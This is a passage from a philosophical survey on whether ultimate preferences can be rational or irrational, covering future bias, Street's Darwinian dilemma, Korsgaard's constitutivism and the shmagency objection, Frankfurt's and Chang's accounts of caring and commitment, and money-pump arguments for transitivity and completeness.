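She loses a pound either way and suffers exactly as much as she would have done without the insurance.

Dougherty's later paper does not rely on insurance. Victoria must choose between an hour in the sun, worth 10 units to her, and an hour of mowing, which costs her 10 units of discomfort but leaves a tidy lawn worth 15. She sunbathes, since mowing would net her only 5. But she cares only a fifth as much about past pleasure and pain as about future pleasure and pain. Once the hour is over, the sunbathing is worth 2 to her, while mowing would have been worth 15 − 2 = 13. She now regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new and values the lawn exactly as before. In another example,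 she decides to spend five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank, and afterwards the five hours no longer seem like enough of a sacrifice.

These examples show that future bias can leave someone worse off, but many other predictable changes in preference can do so in the same way. Someone who sells her coat cheaply every spring and buys another every autumn loses money, and we would tell her to plan ahead without saying that either preference was mistaken. Street's Indy has the same view of Tuesdays every day of the week, so nobody could exploit him by waiting for it to change. If being open to exploitation were the test of a mistaken preference, future bias would be worse than Indy's kind of indifference, which is not how most people see them. Dougherty concedes that a reader may be more confident that future bias is rational than that his premises are true, but he hopes that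 several such arguments together will weaken that confidence.

*Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* (Phillips 2021) argues that both sides are wrong because future bias is neither rational nor irrational. Phillips thinks a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could, in principle, imagine both alternatives well enough to base her preference on what she imagines. For pleasures and pains, she must be able to imagine experiencing them. A preference for sitting on a round square over standing on a round triangle would fail this test, since nobody can imagine either.

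This could make future bias hard to assess, because the patient can imagine ten hours of surgery from the inside, but its being over is no part of how it feels. But the same difficulty seems to apply to whether a pain falls on a Tuesday. It might also be enough for the patient to understand that the surgery is over, without being able to feel this in imagination. Phillips's view does offer a way out of a puzzle that Parfit raised. People who think it irrational to prefer a worse pain because it is further off usually say that timing doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and this seems to count equally against future bias. If nobody can assess future bias as rational or irrational, these people don't have to explain why they treat the two preferences differently.

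### The Darwinian dilemma

All these examples rely on our judgements about what is worth preferring. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that realists have no right to trust those judgements. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. According to the realist, truths about value do not depend on what anyone values.
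3. Either selection pushed our ancestors' values towards these truths, or it did not.
4. If it did not, our values could match the truths only by an enormous coincidence, and we should not trust them.
5. If it did, grasping the truths presumably helped our ancestors to survive. But there is a simpler explanation of what they valued. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not children's lives were valuable.

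The realist therefore has to accept either a general scepticism about value or a poor scientific hypothesis.

The usual realist reply is that no coincidence is needed. Selection favoured creatures that hate agony, because agony usually accompanies injury. Agony is also bad, so selection led creatures to hate something that really is bad, even though its badness did not cause them to hate it. The same could be said of caring for one's children.

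This reply assumes that agony is bad, which is the kind of judgement Street has put in doubt. Parfit defended the assumption by imagining a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet this demand, but that would not be evidence that the clock was wrong. Parfit conceded that if evolution had produced most of our beliefs about value, we would have strong reason to doubt our ability to recognise which of them are credible, but he argued over several pages that it had not.

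In *Knowing What Matters* (2012), Chappell thinks that Parfit should have conceded nothing. On Parfit's view, truths about value have no effects, so something else must have caused our beliefs about them. If evolution didn't, upbringing or culture did, and those causes are no more closely connected to the truths. Street's challenge would therefore remain even if biologists found that natural selection had little to do with human values. Chappell later wrote in *Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that Parfit had made his view "hostage to empirical fortune".

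Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without evidence, that he has won the New York lottery. There are countless consistent sets of values, and in her view the realist has no good reason to think that his own is the correct one. Chappell answers that a lottery player should give every ticket the same odds because a chance process picks the winner, whereas no chance process decided whether pain is bad. Chappell thinks it far more likely that pain is bad than good, and the lottery comparison does not show that he must give the two equal odds.

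Chappell also distinguishes between two kinds of luck. If a person correctly guesses the answer to a sum, she is lucky, and we shouldn't rely on her next answer. If she was lucky to have a good teacher, her answers are still reliable. He thinks that people who hate agony are lucky only in the second way.

A creature who thinks agony is good could give the same defence of its own values. It could say that selection luckily gave it the right attitude to agony, and that it sees no reason to treat our view as equally likely. Chappell accepts this, and says that such a creature is wrong about agony. His reply shows that realists can keep their values without contradicting themselves, but it gives little help to someone who isn't already sure that either side is right.

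Street's argument is also limited, because it concerns what we can know. There could be truths about value that nobody is in a position to discover. The man who loves pain might then still be mistaken, but so might the rest of us, and we would have no way to tell which. Street avoids this problem by rejecting realism and holding that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values.

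Another kind of realist thinks truths about value are easy to come by. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the philosopher Timothy Williamson replies to Street that communities with different values may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. The paper accepts this, but argues that the underlying problem is deciding what to do. Suppose people who hate pain and people who love it use "good" for two different properties, and each group describes its own property correctly. Neither group would then have a false belief about what is good in its own sense, but a person who knew about both properties would still have to decide which to pursue.

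### Induction and minds that nothing persuades

Chappell's other defence is that basic rules of belief are in the same position as basic values. Most people take the sun's having risen every day as evidence that it will rise tomorrow. A counter-inductivist would take it as evidence that it won't. If we told him that his method had always failed, he would conclude that it was about to work. We can't show that he is wrong without using induction, and he can use his own rule to defend it, but hardly anyone trusts induction less for this reason.

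The comparison with induction defeats one simple argument against realism, that a judgement with no independent support can't be justified. Anyone who accepts that argument should give up induction too. The comparison also raises a problem for a Humean who says that a man is unreasonable if he believes, without evidence, that his train is late. If that is a fact about reasons that doesn't depend on what the man cares about, the Humean needs to explain why there are no such facts about preferences.

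Still, the two cases differ. Creatures that learned from the past survived because the world is fairly regular, so that regularity helps to explain why we use induction. The badness of agony plays no such role in explaining why we hate it, since creatures that hated agony survived because agony goes with injury. A realist can correctly point out that our evidence for the first explanation itself depends on induction. But someone who trusts induction can at least explain why it works, whereas someone who trusts her hatred of agony can explain why that hatred is correct only by assuming that agony is bad.

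People sometimes argue more broadly that basic values can't be justified because no argument for them would persuade everyone. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky generalizes this point, arguing that for any argument, some possible mind would not accept it. A mind is a physical system, and to accept an argument it has to move from one state to another. For any system that makes the move, we can describe another that receives the same argument and does something else. He adds that a trillion bits could specify two to the trillionth power possible minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

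The number of possible minds proves little by itself, since every member of an infinite set can share a property, as all even numbers are divisible by two. Whether every mind must accept certain arguments depends on what being a mind requires. Perhaps a system that never drew even the simplest logical conclusions wouldn't count as a mind. But it is hard to see why a system that planned, learned and calculated wouldn't count just because it loved agony.

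Yudkowsky is probably right that no argument against loving pain would persuade every possible mind, but it doesn't follow that nothing justifies hating pain. Some possible mind would also reject any proof that seven times eight is fifty-six, and that doesn't make the proof any worse. Requiring an argument to persuade every rational mind doesn't help either. If being rational includes caring about what is really worth caring about, the man who loves agony may not be rational, and his refusal doesn't matter. If it requires only consistency, he may be rational, but so may the counter-inductivist, who expects the future not to resemble the past, and whose refusal would then count against induction too.

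Chappell likewise says that nobody could justify anything to a person who questions everything, and that a realist should aim only to show that she can reasonably keep her view. He adds that she may be more confident that even a lover of pain shouldn't torture people for no reason than she is of any sceptical principle. This kind of confidence supports some realist claims better than others. Almost everyone thinks their own future agony is worth avoiding. People agree much less about agony that is already over. Parfit would be relieved that it was over, Brink thinks this relief would be irrational, and Phillips thinks it would be neither rational nor irrational.

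## Can an agent's own will or point of view supply the grounds?

We can check the judgement that agony is bad only against other judgements about value. Some philosophers conclude that the grounds for a preference must come from the person who has it, either from her will or from everything she already cares about. On either view, it isn't clear how what she wills or cares about could justify anything if she could just as easily have willed or cared about something else.

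### What anyone who acts has to value

Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that there is one thing everyone who acts must value. *Valuing humanity* breaks her argument into numbered steps, and a shorter version runs as follows:

1. A self-conscious creature can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To act, she then needs a reason.
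2. What she treats as a reason depends on how she sees and values herself, for example as a mother or a nurse. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She can't see value in any particular identity simply as such. She can value it only because it gives her reasons to live by.
4. That makes sense only if she thinks that her life as an agent who acts on reasons is valuable.
5. To value life as an agent of this kind is to value one's humanity. So she must value her own humanity.

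Someone who asks why she should value anything is already looking for reasons, and Korsgaard thinks this commits her to valuing her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing everyone's, and she declares that "Enlightenment morality is true".

Many readers get stuck at the fourth step, because something can make a value possible without being valuable itself. A man who lives for revenge would have nothing to live for if nobody had injured him, but he needn't be glad of the injury. Korsgaard could reply that he can see the injury from the outside, as something that happened to him, but can't see his own capacity to act on reasons that way. Even so, he might think of that capacity as merely useful.

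If the argument works, it grounds one ultimate preference and rules out any others that conflict with it. It still leaves a lot open. The nurse could have become a soldier, and the man who loves pain could value his humanity and still love pain, as some ascetics perhaps do.

### The shmagent

Korsgaard is a constitutivist, someone who tries to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent. She thinks agents aim at self-constitution, which roughly means making themselves into unified authors of what they do. Velleman thinks they aim to understand themselves.

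Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists say agency requires. Told that he can't count as acting without that aim, he answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." He is like someone who moves chess pieces around without caring about checkmate. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason. Enoch thinks we would likewise need a reason to be agents, which the aims of agency can't supply.

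Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency covers far more, since a person is acting both when she plays chess and when she leaves the board to go home. Second, she is still exercising agency while she considers whether to give it up. A chess player can stop playing to ask whether chess is worth her time, but someone who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is already acting as one by weighing reasons.

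People can still stop being agents, by falling asleep or by killing themselves. But a person who is considering suicide is looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides on it, she has to act as an agent until she has carried it out. There could also be creatures with no interest in reasons. Ferrero says that if one of them happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, it would be no more of a threat to constitutivism than a trained parrot.

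Enoch anticipated something like this and suggested that the shmagent might be unable to leave the game but play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest". Ferrero answers that this makes sense only for ordinary games. A man with a gun to his head can make legal chess moves while caring only about staying alive, so he is only pretending to play. But pretending is something people do for reasons, so nobody could pretend to be an agent without being one.

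This stops the shmagent from arguing, but it doesn't prove him wrong, as Ferrero admits. Enoch had also written that we answer a sceptic to resolve a tension in our own commitments, and needn't defeat a real person. On that reading, his objection doesn't require a shmagent. An ordinary agent could accept that she can't help having a certain aim and still wonder whether it is worth having. Enoch presses this point against appeals to inescapability in *Shmagency revisited* (2011). Anyone making a decision, for example, has to assume that more than one option is open to her, but that doesn't show that the future is open.

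Ferrero accepts that an agent can ask whether she has reason to be an agent, and he thinks nothing guarantees that the answer is yes. If the answer were no, she would have a reason to immediately stop responding to reasons, but if she stopped for that reason, she would still be responding to one.

Some later writers think the whole exchange puts too much weight on this question. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that people have greatly overestimated the objection, because both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. A woman who had no good reason to become a mother still has plenty of reasons to feed her child. This is a fair reply to Enoch's demand, although the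 mother's reasons seem to come from what the child needs and not from the definition of a mother. A constitutivist would have to find something in agency that gives agents reasons in the way the child's needs give the mother hers.

Ferrero's defence is also limited, because it covers agency only in a thin sense, as the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. Someone who acts for reasons but has no interest in self-constitution is an agent in this sense, and Ferrero would say she simply disagrees with Korsgaard about what agency involves. He leaves open whether any substantive norms follow. The man who loves pain can weigh reasons, make plans and defend his choices, so he already has everything that Ferrero shows to be inescapable. If a constitutivist adds a richer aim that would condemn his love of pain, the man can ask why he should adopt it and still be an agent in the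 thin sense.

### Reasons from where a person stands

Street thinks that a person's reasons come from their own values. Her paper *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) defines constructivism by the practical standpoint, which is the point of view of someone who values things. A person has reason to do whatever follows from that standpoint together with the facts. Philosophers often describe constructivism instead as the view that some procedure generates the correct principles, which Street finds inadequate. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a commentary on her earlier work, she holds that a judgement about one's reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of one's other judgements about reasons.

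If people's reasons depend on what they value, they can still be wrong about those reasons. Suppose a gardener cares more about her bees than about her roses, and thinks she has reason to spray the roses for greenfly. She doesn't know that the spray kills bees. Given what she values, she is wrong about what she has reason to do, and we don't need to suppose that bees have value independently of anyone's attitudes. Someone can also be wrong while knowing all the facts. If a man is deeply convinced that suffering matters whoever it happens to, but also thinks that he may ignore the suffering of foreigners, he is mistaken by the standard of his own convictions.

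For Street, valuing something means taking oneself to have a reason. Quinn's radio man has an urge to turn on radios but doesn't think anything counts in favour of doing so. The urge is therefore not one of his values, and his case is no problem for her view.

Valuing also comes with some minimal standards. If a woman says that she must catch the 8.15, knows that she has to leave now to catch it, and sees no reason to leave, then she doesn't really think she must catch it. These standards are about as hard to escape as Ferrero's thin agency and have about as little content. Any further content comes from what the person happens to value.

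Street accepts that nothing grounds a person's values as a whole. She denies that this is a defect, because someone who set aside all their values at once would have no standard for judging them right or wrong. Any single value can still have support from the others. The values a person starts with are therefore contingent, but the person can criticize nearly any of them by appealing to the others.

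An agent's values can't be criticized from within the agent's own point of view if nothing in it conflicts with them. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher of ethics, imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts, and has no other value that conflicts with this one. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on another of Street's papers, compares three responses to him. Kantians say no such agent could exist. Realists say he could, but that it would be wrong for him to act on his values. Humeans such as Street say he could exist and could have a reason to torture people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought realism was more plausible than its rivals, even if realists had no answer to Street's Darwinian challenge, because only realists could hold that torture is wrong always and everywhere.

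Street accepts the consequence. As with the man who ignores his Tuesdays, she wants us to imagine Caligula in detail, and when we do, he is not much like a human being. He has no pity, no friendships that his cruelty might spoil, and no wish to be anything other than cruel. Actual torturers probably care about something that gives them a reason to stop, in which case Street can say that they are mistaken. Our own values also give us excellent reasons to lock Caligula up.

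But Street can't say that Caligula is missing anything. If his victim explains how much it hurts, Caligula agrees, and by the only standard that applies to his reasons he is right to carry on. Street is asking people to give up a conviction that many hold more firmly than any theory of reasons. It seems fair to count that against her, though it isn't decisive, since she argues that such convictions are poor evidence. She also compares realism to a lottery, and places Caligula and other coherent eccentrics, such as a man devoted to counting blades of grass, among the losers. Chappell rejects that comparison in *Moral Lottery* (2011).

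Street has looked for something that would follow from every standpoint after all. *Objectivity and Idolatry* examines her attempt to show that objective moral rules are the only solution to a universal problem of loss. Anyone who values something can lose it, including Caligula. But it is hard to see why this would lead him to spare his victims, since the obvious way for him to avoid loss is to make sure he has plenty of them. The paper also questions whether it is rational to search for such a vindication, and suggests that wishful thinking explains people's belief in objective morality at least as well as anything else.

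### Cares a person cannot help having

Harry Frankfurt thinks that some of what we care about is not up to us. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he uses Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other as an example of what he calls volitional necessity. Luther had the strength to walk away and knew how to do it, but he couldn't bring himself to want to. An addict may also be unable to do otherwise, but he may hate the craving that drives him, whereas Luther endorsed what constrained him.

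Love is Frankfurt's main example. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he says that his children are valuable to him because he loves them, and that he didn't come to love them by noticing their value. He loved them before they were born. His love gives him reasons to protect them, and he thinks this is how chains of justification end. A person who tries to work out from scratch how she should live needs some way to tell which considerations count, and she can't have one unless she already cares about something. So she first has to ask what she does care about, which is a question of fact.

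On this account, the chain ends in something groundless and contingent, but not in a whim. A father can't simply decide to stop loving his daughter. Such a care can guide a life because a person can't drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Caring about something, even wholeheartedly, doesn't explain why the care should have any authority. Some people can't help loving someone who beats them, and may even endorse their love, but their friends don't think this settles whether they have reason to stay. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that love responds to reasons, and that a parent's reason for love is the relationship to the child. If so, a father who feels nothing for his daughter is failing to respond to a reason he has. If the reason depended on his already loving her, his indifference would leave him with one reason fewer and, at least as far as love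 is concerned, nothing to reproach himself for.

Frankfurt himself seems to need a further standard. He imagines a man who cares very much about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. By caring, the man does make avoiding them important to him, but Frankfurt says he is mistaken to give importance to something that isn't worth caring about. Frankfurt's account of what is worth caring about is mostly that some things suit a person's capacity for caring better than others do, so that caring about them makes more of a difference to his life. That may rule out avoiding cracks for most of us, but it couldn't rule it out for a man whose capacity for caring it suited perfectly.

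### Commitment where other reasons run out

Ruth Chang gives the will a smaller role. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she accepts that many of our reasons are "given", meaning that we don't create them by willing. But she thinks given reasons sometimes don't settle a choice, and that a person can then create a new reason by making a commitment.

Suppose a graduate is choosing between training as a potter and training as a lawyer, and after long thought she finds neither career better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one would decide the matter. Yet if the law firm offered her another £500 a year, she might still not find law the better choice. Chang says that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare besides better, worse and equal. A person with such preferences seems to violate the completeness axiom of expected utility theory,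 because she neither prefers one option nor ranks them equally.

The graduate could toss a coin, but Chang thinks she could also commit herself to pottery by putting her will behind something about it, such as the chance to make things with her hands. That feature already counted in favour of pottery, and her commitment makes it count for more. She then has most reason to become a potter, though she would have had most reason to become a lawyer if she had committed herself to law instead.

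Chang lets commitments create reasons only where given reasons don't settle the choice. Otherwise, a man could justify kicking his dog by committing himself to kicking it. So the man who loves agony can't make his preference reasonable by committing himself to it, unless agony and its absence were already on a par. Chang's account therefore needs a separate explanation of where given reasons come from, which is what Hume, Parfit and Street disagree about.

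The commitment itself raises a dilemma. If the graduate has a reason to commit herself to pottery over law, then her reasons hadn't run out, but if she has none, the commitment looks like a coin toss. Chang would say that it differs from a coin toss because the graduate makes herself into someone for whom pottery matters more, and she takes responsibility for that. This is a good description of how some people experience such choices. They could have chosen otherwise, and nothing favoured the choice when they made it, but it doesn't feel random to them.

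It is harder to show that the commitment creates a reason. After three years of learning to throw pots, the graduate has skills, friends and a kiln, which are ordinary given reasons to continue. To isolate the effect of the commitment, we have to imagine that the law firm offers its extra £500 only hours after she commits herself. If she now has a reason to turn it down that she lacked the day before, her will must have created it. Some people will feel that she does have such a reason. Others will think that it isn't much of a reason, because she can cancel it whenever she wants by committing herself to something else.

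### Whether it matters that one could have cared about something else

People often feel that a value is weaker once they learn they owe it to an accident. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen took this worry seriously in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had gone to Oxford as a graduate student when he could have gone to Harvard, and there he came to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. He later noticed that people who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the arguments. Cohen thought he would probably have rejected the distinction too if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him because he couldn't claim Oxford had given him better reasons.

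He also imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument that the other hasn't heard, and each realises that she would have her sister's faith if she had been raised as her sister was. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and saw that his own belief in equality depended on his upbringing in a similar way. He kept the belief but didn't claim to have shown that doing so was rational.

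The twins have a problem because each knows of someone equally intelligent and well informed who reached the opposite view by the same kind of route. If there is a truth about the matter, at least one upbringing led to error, and neither twin can point to anything that makes her own upbringing more reliable. Contingency alone can't be what worries him, since people also learn their multiplication tables through schooling.

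How far this applies to preferences depends on what claims they include. A mother knows that if she had conceived a month later, she would have had and loved a different child. Knowing this doesn't make her love her child any less, and it would be strange if it did, because her love never implied that everybody should love this child most. Cohen's egalitarianism, however, included the view that people who defend great inequality are mistaken, and a value that includes such a claim is open to the twins' doubt. Street could tell Cohen that there is no independent truth for his upbringing to have missed, but if Cohen accepted this, he would have to give up the thought that his opponents are wrong whatever their own values imply.

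Thomas Nagel considers a more general doubt in *The Absurd* (1971). Human beings take their lives seriously, but they can also step back and see everything they take seriously as arbitrary or open to question. He thinks life is absurd because we can do both and can't give up either. He rejects the common argument that life is absurd because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter now that it won't matter then. He also rejects the argument that chains of justification never end within life, since a person with a headache needs no further reason to take an aspirin.

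Stepping back from our aims doesn't show that relieving a headache is a waste of time, because it supplies no better standard to judge by. Nagel compares it to wondering whether all of life is a dream, after which people return to their ordinary beliefs but hold them with a certain irony. He recommends the same irony about our aims. He thinks despair and heroic defiance both take the problem too seriously, since if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either.

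The twins can't dispose of their doubt so easily. It comes from a particular rival view and doesn't require them to suspend everything they care about, so they still have standards to judge by. Each can ask whether her parents kept books from her, or whether she would have found the same arguments convincing from a stranger. Some convictions survive such questions better than others. But if a twin has asked all these questions and finds that she still cares about equality, and could easily have grown up not caring, the accident of her childhood gives her a reason to listen to the people she disagrees with, but not to want what they want.

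## Does the demand for consistency settle what to prefer?

Humeans, realists and constructivists mostly agree that something is wrong with a person whose preferences conflict with one another. A critic who points out the conflict appeals only to what the person already prefers, and so doesn't have to rely on any independent truth about value. If this kind of criticism were strong enough, it might settle what people should prefer even if nothing grounds their ultimate preferences individually.

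### The stamp dealer

The standard example is a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that she will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays 10 cents to swap it for C, 10 cents to swap C for B, and 10 cents to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the swaps. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

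The money pump doesn't work on a collector who knows what the dealer is planning. She can see that if she ever held B, she would pay to get A back. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A and 30 cents poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid 10 cents, so she makes only the first swap and keeps a stamp she prefers to A.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a better version, which he developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The collector owns A and knows that the dealer will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

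1. She keeps A and pays him 10 cents.
2. She swaps A for B, free of charge.
3. She swaps A for C, free of charge.

If she reached the third offer, she would accept it, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she would in effect be choosing between B and C, so she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between ending up with B and paying 10 cents to keep A. Having A rather than B is worth 10 cents to her, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

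This version still needs several assumptions:

- The collector cares about money, or about something else the dealer can take, and would give up a little of it for each swap she likes.
- She predicts her own later choices and takes them into account.
- What she should choose at any point depends only on what she can still get.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
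- If a set of preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, the preferences are irrational even if she never meets that situation.

People have challenged the argument at each of these points. Someone might say that she prefers C to A but wouldn't pay anything to swap A for C. Gustafsson replies that if she really prefers C, she must prefer it by some margin, however small. She might also say that she will never meet such a dealer. He answers that her rationality can't depend on whom she happens to meet, and he doesn't claim that cycles usually do harm.

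A more popular response is that the collector can decide in advance to refuse every offer, and stick to that plan. But when the third offer comes she prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means choosing what she likes less. If she sticks to it by coming to prefer A to C, her preferences are no longer cyclic, and the argument has succeeded. If she can make herself unable to accept, she has an option that the original set-up did not include.

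These replies seem fair, but she might instead care, for its own sake, about keeping to her plans or not being exploited. Gustafsson says this would be irrational, and he acknowledges that saying so departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. This is a large concession, because the money pump was supposed to work without any judgement about what is worth caring about.

### People who can't rank two things

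Another limit of the classic money pump, which Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, is that it applies to cycles of strict preference and not to other failures of transitivity. Suppose a woman cares only about how her coffee tastes. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she prefers three lumps to one. Her rankings aren't transitive, but she has no reason to pay for a swap between two cups she ranks equally.

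Gustafsson has an argument against her too, but it assumes completeness, the rule that a rational person can compare any two options. His arguments for independence and continuity also assume it, and he describes the continuity argument as only almost a money pump. His case for expected utility theory therefore depends on completeness, the hardest of the four rules to defend.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one compared them, so a person can have complete preferences without having compared everything, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. She violates completeness if she makes a comparison and still doesn't rank either option at least as high as the other. This might happen to someone comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda, and it happened to the graduate torn between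 pottery and law.

To exploit such a person, the dealer needs a longer list of offers. Suppose a woman owns an apple and can't rank it against an orange, and a few pennies either way make no difference to that. The dealer again stops as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. She keeps the apple and pays a penny.
2. She keeps the apple and pays two pennies.
3. She swaps the apple for an orange, free of charge.
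4. She swaps the apple for an orange and pays a penny.

Her preferences would allow either answer at the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with an orange and a penny less, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to a free orange. Gustafsson concludes that she should play safe and take the free orange. At the second offer, she would then choose between the orange and the apple less two pennies, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks the loss of two pennies, with no chance of anything she prefers to the apple less one penny. So she plays safe again and pays the penny, although she could have kept the apple without paying.

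The argument depends on the rule about playing safe, and the rule is hard to accept. The woman doesn't need protection from what she might do at the fourth offer, because she can keep the apple. She could make it her policy never to accept anything worse than an option she has already refused. For example, after turning down a free orange, she would also turn down an orange that costs a penny. Unlike the stamp collector's resolve, this policy never requires her to choose what she likes less in this sequence, because it applies only where her preferences leave the choice open.

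Gustafsson would object that once the free orange is gone, it shouldn't affect her choice. He may be right that nothing requires her to follow the policy. But to resist the dealer, she only has to be allowed to follow it and to expect that she will. Gustafsson thinks his argument is just as plausible for someone who is certain how she will choose later. This seems wrong, since a woman who is certain she will keep her apple would be paying a penny to guard against nothing.

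*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the use of these arguments in AI safety, also argues that the completeness pump relies on an assumption that is probably false. It stresses that conclusions drawn from money pumps are not theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did prove a theorem, but it shows what follows if someone obeys the rules and doesn't address whether anyone should.

There may even be good reasons for failing to rank two things. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, describe a person deciding whether to have a child. She wants a family and is curious about what her child would be like, but she also wants to sleep through the night and worries that the child might be unhappy. After thinking it over, she judges neither option to be better. Feldman and Hazlett argue that her desire to have a child and her desire not to have one are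 both fitting, because each option would be good in some ways and it is fitting to want whatever is good. She might have to toss a coin, but that wouldn't make her think either option was better.

Completeness requires this woman to prefer one option or rank the two exactly equally. If she is right about her reasons, they support none of these rankings, so she could satisfy completeness only by adopting a ranking that has no ground.

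### Consistent in too many ways

Even if we set completeness aside and agree that cycles are irrational, the collector has learned little about what to prefer. There are six ways to rank three stamps without ties, and the dealer can't money-pump her whichever she adopts. Nor can he money-pump the man who loves pain, if that man's preferences are otherwise consistent.

The rule against cycles doesn't even determine which preference a person in one should change. Gustafsson opens his book with an example from 1955 about academic jobs. You prefer a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and you prefer B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in each case the extra prestige outweighs the slightly lower salary. But you prefer C to A because C pays a lot more. Reversing any one of these preferences would break the cycle.

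| Preference you reverse | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Reversing a single preference moves one job in that pair to the top and the other to the bottom, and each such repair makes a different job the best. If you decide you would rather be an associate professor than a full one, and change nothing else, the full professorship becomes the worst of the three. You could also reverse two preferences, or rank all three jobs equally. To choose sensibly among these repairs, you would have to decide how much money a title is worth to you. A method for merging conflicting preferences might pick a repair, but it would need more information, such as how strongly you hold each preference.

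Longer cycles make the problem worse. Quinn, who invented the radio man, also imagined a man fitted with a device that has settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each step adds so little pain that he always prefers to take the money, but the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

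Suppose he reverses one preference in the circle, so that he prefers setting 15 to setting 16, and keeps the rest. Setting 15 is now the best and setting 16 the worst, below even the agony of setting 1000. Nobody would want that ranking. It would be more reasonable to reverse every step from 15 upwards, which means changing 985 preferences. But he would be just as consistent if he reversed every step from 40 upwards, or from 400. To decide where to start reversing, he needs a view about how much pain the money is worth.

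### Why the collector should mind

The collector might ask why she should repair her preferences. She lost 30 cents, but only by making swaps that she thought were improvements and would happily make again. The dealer's critics say that she ended up with the same stamp and less money. That comparison counts against her swaps, but she can point to three that count in favour of them.

Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, would seem committed to ranking $1 and $2 equally. Similar steps would lead her to treat many other things as equal, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. If she implicitly values everything the same, she has no more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent.

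But this last argument assumes that she accepts transitivity. Without it, we can't infer a ranking of the money from her two rankings of the apple, and she presumably prefers $2 to $1. The collector, too, can compare the beginning and end of her visit directly. She prefers having A to having A and being 30 cents poorer, so by her own preferences the visit left her worse off.

That gives her a reason to avoid the loss, which she could do by staying out of stamp shops. It gives her a reason to change her preferences only if doing so is the easier way to avoid it. She may have a better reason to change them. If the dealer offered her any one of the three stamps as a gift, she would prefer another to whichever she picked. Someone indifferent among the stamps would get no guidance from her preferences either, but would be content with any of them.

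### Maurice's holidays

Even criticizing cyclic preferences may require judgements about value. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues against "moderate" Humeans, who think that no single preference can be irrational but that a set of preferences can be if it is inconsistent. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument step by step in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*.

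Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, but Maurice says that we have misdescribed his options. If he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he would be a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome isn't cowardly. So he counts four outcomes, which he ranks in this order:

1. home, having turned down Rome
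2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

This list has no cycle, and explanations like Maurice's are often right. Mamou borrows another explanation from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend lets you choose between two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big apple and a small one, you politely take the small one, and nobody would call you irrational for it.

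But anyone can do the same. The stamp collector can describe each stamp together with the one she turned down, so that A-rather-than-B and A-rather-than-C are different outcomes. Her three choices then involve six outcomes, none of which appears in more than one choice, so the choices can't form a cycle. The same redescription can make any other pattern of choices between pairs consistent.

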